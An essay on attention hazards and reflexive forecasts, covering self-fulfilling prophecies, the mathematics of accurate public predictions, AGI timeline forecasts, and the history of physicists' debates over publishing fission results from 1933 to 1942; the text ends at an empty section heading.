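# Attention hazards in forecasting: how predictions about a technology can change its development

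## What an attention hazard is, and how a forecast can change its own outcome

An attention hazard is a risk created by drawing attention to an idea or fact, even one that is already public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in a catalogue of the ways knowledge can do harm, and most of his examples concern weapons and enemies. Forecasts can create the same kind of risk. When a respected scientist predicts that a technology will arrive within ten years, some people who hear the forecast can bring the date nearer by working on the technology or funding it, and others can delay it through regulation. The forecast then becomes one of the causes of the event it describes. Social scientists call this reflexivity and have argued about it since the 1920s, mostly in relation to prices and elections.

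### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, whether the information causes harm itself or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's examples are making a bomb from nuclear fission and growing bacteria along a gradient of antibiotic so that they evolve resistance. A well-prepared developer who has the idea can work out the details, and sometimes it helps just to learn that someone else has succeeded.

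An attention hazard is the remaining case, in which both the idea and the data are already public. Drawing attention to them can still help an adversary, because there are countless ways to do harm, most of them poor, and finding a good one takes time. Suppose an attacker has a hundred methods to consider, each takes a month to assess, and only one works. The search will take about fifty months on average. If a public debate among defenders narrows the field to the five most worrying methods, including the one that works, the average falls to three months, even though nobody has published a new technical fact. Bostrom concludes that defenders' findings become more useful to an enemy as the defenders get better at identifying their own worst weaknesses.

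Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment will infer that the idea is worth having. His example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

A hazard is a risk, so a forecast can be a hazard even if no harm ever follows. An explanatory post for the research group Convergence Analysis makes this point about information hazards, and proposes the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody can give a specific reason to expect harm. Without some such limit, the label would apply to all of biology. Bostrom deliberately leaves false information out of his definition, but a forecast is neither true nor false when it is published, and a badly mistaken one may attract as much money as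 a good one. People often respond to the fact that a credible person expects the thing to happen, which is already true when the forecast appears.

### What a forecast draws attention to

A technical paper can describe a method in full and still leave readers unsure whether it will achieve its goal. A forecaster who names a date tells them that the goal is possible and roughly how soon someone could reach it. She often also states or implies who is likely to reach it first. Each of these shortens someone's search. A researcher worries less about a dead end, an investor whose fund must pay out in ten years can distinguish a technology expected in 2030 from one expected in 2060, and a government learns which foreign laboratory to watch.

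Some forecasters want this attention, such as a company founder who is raising money or a scientist who is warning a minister. Others attract it as a by-product, such as a researcher who fills in a survey or someone who estimates future electricity demand for an energy planner. A forecaster's purpose affects how far readers can trust the stated forecast (what the expert tells an audience) as a guide to the private forecast (what the expert expects, whether or not she says it). Someone who wants a reaction has a motive for shading, which means stating a forecast that is earlier, later, surer or vaguer than the private one because of its expected effect.

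The purpose of a forecast is a much worse guide to whether the attention it draws does harm. A survey answer can end up in an investor's prospectus and help to start a race that the respondent never wanted. A fundraising pitch can alarm a legislature. Attention is useful when it brings defences or restraint, such as a vaccine programme, safety research or a treaty, and harmful when it raises the danger faster than anyone can respond. A single announcement will usually do some of both, because it reaches both the people building the technology and the people working on defences.

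### Four channels

The first people a forecast can influence are researchers choosing what to work on. A doctoral student commits several years to a problem, so a credible prediction that a field will soon yield results makes that field more attractive. But a forecast does not necessarily speed up development. A student who believes that a large laboratory will solve the problem within two years may sensibly choose another one, or may work on making the result safe.

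Predictions of when a technology will arrive also affect investment, but the need for investment can affect the predictions too. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people) often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. If companies predict earlier arrival when they need capital, an observer who sees investment follow a series of bold forecasts can infer very little about which caused the other.

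A forecast can also create race dynamics, in which competitors speed up, and often take less care, because each believes another may get there first. Even a competitor that doubts the forecast may speed up if it thinks a rival believes the forecast and is acting on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that the heads of the most influential AI companies predict AGI or something like it soon, and that most of them also advocate racing for it. It denies, however, that a race to AGI is already under way. A public prediction of a race is thus weak evidence that one exists, though it may help to start one.

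Regulation is the channel where it is hardest to guess whether a forecast will speed up or slow down a technology. A forecast that the technology will arrive soon can frighten legislators into requiring licenses or banning it. The same forecast can also be used to argue for leaving the industry alone. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* describes this use, arguing that talk of imminent AGI supports calls for quick investment and light regulation. If the forecast date is distant, officials may set the issue aside.

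### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

The standard account of how a belief can make itself true is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948). In his invented example, the Last National Bank is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the withdrawals ruin a bank that would otherwise have lasted for years. Merton thinks this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. In another of his examples, two nations become convinced that war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" preparations with "defensive" ones, and the stockpiles help to cause the war.

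In a footnote he calls the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", now more often called a self-defeating prophecy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the everyday example of traffic forecasts. If a service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

Merton required the belief to be false at the outset. That condition is hard to apply to technology, because nobody can say whether a forecast of "2040" was false in 2025. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, instead refers to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. A looser definition is enough for forecasts. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it true, or truer, and self-defeating if publishing it makes it false, or less true. Biggs also requires that at least some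 of the people involved mistake the order of causes, which is worth remembering even though the looser definition omits it. The depositors conclude that the bank was unsound all along. Similarly, people in an industry that has spent ten years and a great deal of money meeting a predicted date may conclude that the forecaster had foreseen what would happen.

### Can any announcement come true?

If publishing a forecast always changes the outcome, it is unclear whether a public forecast can ever be right. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts issued with authority and reach could not be. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), which dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year with work on election forecasts that send voters towards the leader or the underdog. Their argument treats the outcome as a function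 $R$ of the announcement. A forecaster who announces $a$ will be right if $R(a) = a$, so the question is whether some $a$ satisfies that equation.

Take an invented technology. If nobody announces anything, it arrives in 2050. If a trusted expert announces year $a$, somewhere between 2030 and 2060, researchers and investors respond, and they bring arrival forward by half the distance between $a$ and 2060:

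$$R(a) = 2050 - 0.5\,(2060 - a)$$

| Year announced | Year of arrival | Error of the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 2050 | 10 years too late |
| 2050 | 2045 | 5 years too late |
| 2040 | 2040 | none |
| 2030 | 2035 | 5 years too early |

If the expert sincerely expects 2050 and says so, her announcement makes the forecast wrong. Setting $R(a) = a$ gives $0.5a = 1020$, so 2040 is the only announcement that comes true. She could also find this date by trial and error on paper. Announcing 2050 yields 2045, announcing 2045 yields 2042.5, and each further correction halves the remaining gap to 2040.

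The existence of such a date does not depend on these particular numbers. On a graph of arrival date against announced date, a diagonal line marks the points where the two agree. The curve starts above the diagonal (2030 yields 2035) and ends below it (2060 yields 2050), so if it has no jumps, it must cross the diagonal somewhere in between. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers many variables at once, but for a single date the intermediate value theorem is enough. The conditions are that the outcome stays within bounds and that the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement produces only a small change in the result.

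A forecaster can know that an accurate announcement exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that she needs the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. In the example, if the audience is half as impressed as she assumed, the factor is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The accurate date moves from 2040 to about 2047, and her corrected announcement of 2040 is followed by arrival in 2045. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) reaches a related result for a forecaster who wants to minimize squared error. If she knows the reaction exactly, she should correct for it in full, and her forecast is unbiased. Her best forecast is generally biased if she is unsure how strongly the audience will react, and for a new technology nobody has much idea how strong the reaction will be.

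Continuity is the less likely of the two conditions to hold, and bans and crash programmes are the sort of reaction that breaks it. In a modified version of the example, the technology will arrive in 2035 if nobody interferes. Any announced date before 2040 frightens the government into a ban, which delays arrival to 2060. If the announced date is 2040 or later, the government considers it too remote to act on, and the technology still arrives in 2035. No announcement can be accurate, because any date before 2040 proves too early and any later date proves too late.

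Researchers disagree about how often the real world looks like this. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version. But *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that critics such as Richard Henshel think social reactions are rarely continuous, and that the 1954 result therefore hardly ever applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. The critics seem to have the stronger case for technologies that can provoke a law or a war effort.

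The expert can be right on average if she randomises her forecasts. Suppose she announces the last day of 2039 one time in five and the first day of 2040 the other four times. Outcomes then average 0.2 × 2060 + 0.8 × 2035 = 2040, which matches her average announcement, although each announcement misses by either twenty years or five. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved more generally that, given enough observed reactions, an algorithm can find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abrupt the reaction. He also proved that such forecasts can account for none of the variation in what happens. The theorem suits a hospital that makes thousands of predictions about patients. It is less useful for forecasting when a technology will arrive, because that happens only once.

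### Two meanings of "the genuine forecast"

The examples show that an expert can have two honest forecasts. In the smooth case, her forecast is 2050 if she says nothing and 2040 if she publicly predicts 2040. If she writes "2050" in her private notes and tells a newspaper "2040", she has not necessarily misled anyone, since 2040 is what she expects once the newspaper prints it. This defence is easy to abuse because the ten-year correction depends on a guess about other people's reactions that nobody can check.

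With the ban, only the first answer still holds. She expects 2035 if she keeps quiet, but no date she could announce would match what she would then expect. She can still make a conditional forecast, 2035 without a ban and 2060 with one, and be right whatever the government does, though the minister may not remember both dates.

A forecast's accuracy also does not determine whether it is dangerous. Suppose that earlier arrival is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. In the smooth case, the one accurate announcement, 2040, removes ten years of preparation, while announcing 2060 removes none but is wrong by a decade. An honest "2050" defeats itself and still does harm, since it brings the technology five years closer. In the case of the ban, an honest "2035" defeats itself and adds twenty-five years of preparation. Whether a forecast is self-fulfilling or self-defeating therefore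 does not settle whether the attention was a hazard. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the general point that a forecaster can predict well either by learning how the world is or by steering it towards the prediction. A record of past accuracy does not show which of these happened, so it is hard to reward experts by results. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) examines this problem.

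### Reflexivity in forecasts of AGI

The most direct institutional treatment of the problem for AI comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the methods behind AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and devote a section to reflexivity. They write that optimistic forecasts drive funding, attract talent and signal that regulation is urgent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic forecasts may slow it by reducing investment or making people complacent. They disclose that three large language models did most of the drafting, and that human researchers directed the work and checked and revised the text.

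They do not treat this effect as a defect to remove, because a shared timeline can help laboratories, investors and governments coordinate, as Moore's law did for the chip industry. It could also help coordinate safety research and preparation for regulation. But they worry that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors, and that a popular narrative can reinforce itself or provoke rules with unintended effects. They advise decision-makers to treat AGI forecasts as inputs into a system that responds to expectations.

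This is sensible, but it only explains how forecasts could affect development. Moore's law is the section's only worked case, and the section doesn't estimate how much any AGI forecast has changed anything. The argument also complicates another part of the report, where Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal because it reveals what the industry believes about near-term progress. If optimistic forecasts drive funding, then some of that investment results from the forecasts, and a reader who treats both as evidence for an early date is double-counting.

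### Telling influence from coincidence

It is always possible that a forecast had no effect, because the technology was already close and the people who went to work on it saw that for themselves, as the forecaster did. Biggs tests for this with a counterfactual, which for a forecast means asking what would have happened if nobody had published it. A belief contributed to the outcome only if a different belief would have changed it.

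Social scientists can sometimes test whether a forecast changed its own outcome. Biggs describes experiments in which researchers pick pupils at random, persuade a teacher that these pupils have unusual promise, and compare their results with their classmates' at the end of the year. Economic historians check whether a bank's earlier accounts and outside shocks predict its failure, and suspect a self-fulfilling panic only if they don't. Tests like these aren't possible for the atomic bomb or AGI, because each has only one history and nobody assigned the forecasts at random.

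The remaining evidence is documents and dates, which can help answer three questions: who reacted, whether they cited the forecast, and whether they would have acted anyway. A claim that a prediction "started a race" should name a person, laboratory or ministry that changed what it was doing. A memorandum, budget request or letter from the time is much stronger evidence that the forecast mattered than a memoir written after the outcome was known. Even a citation from the time may be a pretext, since officials who want money will quote whatever prediction helps. The third question is the hardest to answer and the easiest to skip. A plan that predates the forecast suggests that they would have acted anyway, as does a rival who never heard of the forecast and did the same thing in the same year. If a funder refused before publication and agreed soon after, with no new experimental result in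 between, that suggests the funder would not have acted without the forecast. Often the documents can support, at most, the claim that the programme would have happened without the forecast, but later or on a smaller scale.

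## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1942: physicists who played down, hid or announced the prospect of a bomb

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who hoped for power from the atom were "talking moonshine". Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and directed the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, so newspapers around the world reported his remark. Less than twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. In between, physicists played down the prospect of such a weapon, tried to keep it secret, discussed it in print and reported it privately to governments. Many of their letters and telegrams survive, so historians can often check who reacted to what.

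### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Newspapers reported his words differently. *The Times*, as reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reported in indirect speech that anyone who expected to find "a source of power in the transformation of the atoms" was talking moonshine. The *New York Times* had a more careful version, quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), in which the moonshine was the claim that anyone can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In New Zealand, the *Ashburton Guardian* ran a short cable, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), which said without qualification that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Within two days, some readers had therefore received a forecast about the equipment of 1933 as a forecast that atomic power was impossible.

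Rutherford was right about the equipment. A year earlier John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had fired protons at lithium and split some of its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles), far more than the proton carried. But nearly all the protons missed. In a 1936 lecture Rutherford put the success rate at one in a hundred million. Even with protons of 20,000 electronvolts, the weakest he mentioned, an experimenter would have used more than 100,000 times the energy that came out.

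Most of his colleagues agreed. I. I. Rabi of Columbia University immediately backed him in the press, Einstein dismissed the idea in 1934, and in 1936 Niels Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy that the goal seemed to grow more remote as physicists learned more. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators at Berkeley, disagreed. He thought reaching the goal was "purely a matter of marksmanship".

### Was Rutherford hiding what he feared?

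*Advent calendar #23* quotes a paper by the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release nuclear energy, and that his later dismissals were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford was shading his forecast, making it far more dismissive in public than in private because he feared what a candid one might start.

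Rutherford had thought about atomic weapons. In August 1914, in the first weeks of the First World War, a reporter asked him about *The World Set Free*, the new novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs. According to the *New Zealand Herald*'s *Radio Activity* (1914), he called Wells's suggestion "a dream of the future", because nobody had found a way to change the rate of radioactive decay, even with extreme heat or cold. But he also said that a pound of the gas that radium gives off would radiate energy at a rate of about 10,000 horsepower and melt any container, and he speculated that with enough of it one might build something like the heat ray in Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. Eighteen months later he told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy of the atom until mankind had learned to live in peace.

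The best evidence for Jenkin's view is a conversation from about 1930. At a Royal Society social event, Rutherford suggested to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this as a serious hint, but Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether Rutherford was passing on an intuition or making small talk. Hankey confirmed the story to the writer Ronald Clark, who published it in 1961, about thirty years after the event, so Hankey may have misremembered the details.

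Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the thesis. Rutherford was just as dismissive of Wells's bombs in 1914, when he knew of no way to make one, and he volunteered a weapon of his own to the reporter. In a private letter of 1922, ten years before James Chadwick discovered the neutron, he told a friend not to be alarmed about atomic disintegration and added that he slept soundly at night. His 1936 lecture is the hardest to explain, because he told his audience that the neutron opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce slow neutrons cheaply and in quantity. That was close to the right answer, and he would have kept it to himself if he had been trying to postpone the bomb.

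All of this also fits a less dramatic account, in which Rutherford thought atomic power very unlikely by any method he knew, said so forcefully in public because sensational journalism irritated him, and mentioned the small remaining chance to an official responsible for considering such risks. Even on this account, the public and the government heard different parts of the same forecast.

### Szilard's chain reaction

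The remark did not end public discussion of atomic energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that year to escape the Nazis and was living in London, had read Wells's novel. Badash and colleagues write that Rutherford's comment bothered him and that he became preoccupied with the problem. He took Rutherford a version of his scheme that used charged particles and could not have worked, and later told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

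Szilard's better idea used neutrons, which have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If the nucleus of some element absorbs one neutron, breaks up and releases two, those two can break up other nuclei in turn, in a process called a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction grows if, on average, more than one of the neutrons from each broken nucleus breaks another, and it dies out if fewer than one does. Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and the candidates he pursued, beryllium and later indium, were wrong.

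Szilard was afraid of the idea of a nuclear chain reaction from the start. In 1934 he began filing British patents, the only means of control he had, and he assigned the one on the chain reaction to the Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think action premature until it was too late to act. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought the reaction unworkable (as it was, with the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind), suspected that he wanted money from the patents, and found scientific secrecy alien.

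Rutherford's dismissal probably did little to bring the bomb closer. Others thought of a neutron chain reaction without any known provocation. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau described one in conversation in 1934, and John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook in 1939 that he had been considering the possibility since 1932–35. Szilard's search failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, just as two chemists in Berlin, who were looking for something else, were finding the reaction he needed. He cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939. If Rutherford's remark had any effect, it was that Szilard had already been worrying about a bomb for five years when fission was discovered.

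### Two ideas of caution

The chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, both in exile in Scandinavia, explained that the nucleus had split in two, and Frisch called this fission. Bohr and Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee newly arrived at Columbia, announced it to physicists in Washington on 26 January 1939. According to the Nuclear Museum, Teller remembered his neighbour whispering, "Perhaps we should not discuss this". The next day Dunning noted that his group at Columbia had agreed to keep the matter "rigorously quiet". But a newspaper reporter had dropped in on the Washington conference, and the story was on the front page of the *Evening Star* by 28 January. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about fission while having his hair cut and ran out before the barber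 had finished.

Nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, or how many. If it released enough, a chain reaction was possible. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the answer secret from Germany. In his "Reminiscences", published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls that he asked Rabi to put this to Fermi, and that Rabi came back with Fermi's reply, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi then went together to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked how remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if they might die of it.

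Szilard thought his lasting disagreement with Fermi began with this conversation. Both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. So they could have agreed on the ten per cent estimate and still disagreed about whether to publish.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose laboratory was the other likely place for the experiment. He later remembered telling Joliot that nothing should be published if neutrons appeared. The surviving letter is much weaker. Szilard said he was writing only because he might have to send a cable in a few weeks. Physicists in America were discussing whether to hold back papers but had decided nothing. He mentioned bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands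 of certain governments", hoped that there would be too few neutrons to matter, and invited Joliot to send any results he had.

Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. So the French learned that they had competitors at Columbia, and had little reason to think these competitors would wait. When no cable came, they assumed that Szilard and his friends had given up the idea.

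### The French refusal

By mid-March Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the neutrons at Columbia, and so had Fermi's group. Both groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought this was wrong but accepted the majority's wish because "after all this is a democracy". The journal agreed to delay publication.

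Almost immediately they learned that Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had published the crucial quantity, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if Columbia kept withholding its results, because the Americans could read Joliot's results but he could not read theirs.

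On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban's, telegraphed a definite plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Scientists could then keep quiet with much less risk of losing credit for their discoveries, and the plan won support quickly. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it, and *Nature* and the Royal Society seemed likely to cooperate. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its papers. Bohr doubted both that a bomb was possible and that anyone could keep the secret, but he went along.

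The French cabled on about 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had already told the press about work by Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Their objection rested partly on a journalist's error. Roberts had seen that the fragments occasionally emit neutrons some seconds after fission, but these neutrons could not sustain a chain reaction. A later Science Service release treated this as the same discovery the French had made. Szilard cabled back to explain the difference. Joliot answered, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

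Joliot gave what he called his only reasons in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he had been one of the first to understand Szilard's concern and that he agreed with a pact in principle. But other laboratories were working on the question, and scientific journals and newspapers had already explained clearly what fission meant for energy. He argued that a pact would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of the research.

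Team members later remembered several more reasons, which Weart collects. These are less flattering to the team than the letter, which is some reason to believe them. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of science and disliked secrecy. The team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible promoters were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and they thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

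George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, then decided that his department should publish too. Szilard later heard that one reason was Rabi's discovery that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results. Szilard had told Goldhaber about them under a pledge of secrecy, but Rabi concluded that the secret was out.

### What publication set off

The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April 1939. Their estimate of about two neutrons per fission made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which put the number between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5. European physicists apparently saw the *Nature* paper before the Columbia ones, so the figure that alarmed them was too high.

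Badash and colleagues and Weart trace the following reactions to that paper, though Weart is unsure about the Soviet case.

| Country | Who reacted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education | The ministry held a conference on 29 April, which resolved to secure all the uranium in Germany |
| Germany | Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth of Hamburg wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive | By summer the army had an office for nuclear research |
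| Britain | George Thomson and Lawrence Bragg alerted the government | On 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and Foreign Office to obtain Belgian uranium |
| Soviet Union | Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Academy of Sciences at about this time | Kurchatov's group studied how neutrons act on uranium, until the war interrupted |

This is good evidence that a publication mattered, because we know who wrote to their governments within days. But they were reacting to a measurement as well as a prediction. A forecaster who had only written that chain reactions looked likely would have given Harteck much less to show the War Office.

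Joliot was also right that most of the idea was already public. *Science News Letter* had connected fission with explosives on 11 February, though it did so to tell readers not to worry. At the end of April a *New York Times* headline read "Vision earth rocked by isotope blast", and a week later the paper's science writer claimed that a tiny amount of the right kind of uranium would blow a hole a hundred miles wide. In June Siegfried Flügge, at a Berlin institute, calculated in a review for a leading German journal that a large enough mass of uranium would explode violently. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

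Even if the French had agreed to the pact, German physicists would still have known about fission, which two Berlin chemists had discovered, and the question about neutrons was obvious. But the experiment was difficult, and Weart believes that only the Paris and Columbia groups were attempting it that winter. A pact might have kept the neutron count out of print for some months, perhaps until the war, when secrecy came anyway, but probably not much longer.

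A few months might not have mattered much, either. The British government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, thought nobody could make a bomb. Lindemann agreed, and had his friend Winston Churchill tell the air minister so. By the autumn, British uranium research was in danger of ending.

Some physicists were still wary of drawing attention to fission, although little was left to hide. In June 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German émigré at Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper on how much material a chain reaction needs. He later explained that the mathematics was not deep, but he did not want to "draw unnecessary attention to something as delicate as that". He published once he was convinced that ordinary uranium would not sustain a chain reaction. C. P. Snow, the scientist and novelist who edited the British magazine *Discovery*, wrote in September that because every large laboratory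 would reach the same results, there was "no ethical problem", and America had to build the bomb before Germany did.

### Two forecasts for governments only

By the summer of 1939, Szilard's immediate worry was that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited him on Long Island and told him about chain reactions, which he had not heard of. The economist Alexander Sachs then persuaded Szilard to send a letter to President Roosevelt, and Einstein signed Szilard's draft, dated 2 August 1939.

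Einstein and Szilard's letter to Roosevelt said that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a port and some of the land around it, but that such bombs might prove too heavy for aircraft. They asked only for someone to act as a link between the government and the physicists, pass on news, help to secure uranium ore and look for private money. Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which met on 21 October and, almost by accident, promised $6,000 for graphite.

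The letter achieved less in its first year than its fame suggests. In a draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard complains that nobody in the United States ran any chain-reaction experiments between June 1939 and April 1940. He eventually tried a threat. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper describing how a reactor of graphite and uranium might work, and took a copy to Einstein, who wrote that the paper would appear in due course if the government was not interested. The committee met again and asked Szilard to defer publication. He had already asked the journal to delay printing, so he may have been bluffing, but the danger of drawing attention to the idea had, unusually, helped the person who wanted it kept quiet. Badash and colleagues think that an American bomb project would probably have started for other reasons if Einstein had never written.

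Frisch and Peierls had a much larger effect. Until 1940 most physicists who considered a bomb thought it would require either tons of natural uranium or a hopeless effort to separate uranium-235, the rare form that fissions easily. Bohr said in 1939 that building one would take the entire efforts of a country. In the spring of 1940 Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham, calculated with Peierls that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. They told the British government in a secret memorandum that a bomb was therefore conceivable during the current war. This revived the failing British programme and encouraged a faltering American one. Much of the British work was later absorbed into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the bomb.

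The Frisch-Peierls memorandum is the clearest case in this history of a forecast changing what governments did. It contained a calculation and no new experiment, and it led officials who had been ready to drop the subject to take it up. Because the memorandum was secret, Germany learned nothing from it. But telling only one's own government can still speed up a weapon if that government is able to build it. Frisch and Peierls had good reason in 1940 to fear a German bomb. Badash and colleagues observe that in hindsight Allied scientists were overly impressed by German capabilities, so they were partly racing a rival who was not close behind.

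### Self-censorship in America

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union kept publishing. Szilard wanted the American government to impose secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral observing the uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

They did so piecemeal at first. Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would create a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner thought his speculation was probably too wild to do any harm, and he found it hard to see the principle behind the secrecy when newspapers had just publicized uranium-235 so widely. He delayed publication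 at Szilard's urging. On 15 June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, the element that turns into plutonium. They had not noticed any connection with fission.

Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin get a general scheme for screening fission papers accepted. Breit, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him such papers before printing them. His group cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. He told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Lawrence wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

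This was close to the plan that had failed in 1939. But by now the German army was defeating France, and the man proposing the plan was a member of the National Academy of Sciences and had the support of a committee. Weart suggests that the French might have found the 1939 plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist had written to them about it.

### The graphite measurement

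In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and withholding that figure may have mattered more than withholding all the other papers. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Fermi and Anderson found that carbon, in the form of pure graphite, absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram then had second thoughts about secrecy and asked him too, and Fermi gave in.

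In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a distinguished experimenter in Heidelberg, also measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. He got more than twice Fermi's value, probably because his graphite contained impurities such as boron. German physicists turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to England, also overestimated the absorption, but other Allied scientists could check their result against Fermi's. Fermi's graphite reactor started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

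Weart writes only that publishing the figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Historians of the German project, including Mark Walker, have given reasons for greater doubt. Wilhelm Hanle, whose talk at Göttingen had prompted Joos's letter in 1939, realised that impurities were the problem and told the army that sufficiently pure graphite would work. The army judged that purifying it would cost more than getting heavy water from Norway. If that is right, Fermi's figure would have strengthened an argument that German officials had already heard and rejected. Even with a working reactor, Germany would also have been a long way from a bomb. Still, Fermi's figure was the secret most worth keeping, because the press had not covered it and a rival had measured the same thing and got it wrong.

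### The silence that Flerov noticed

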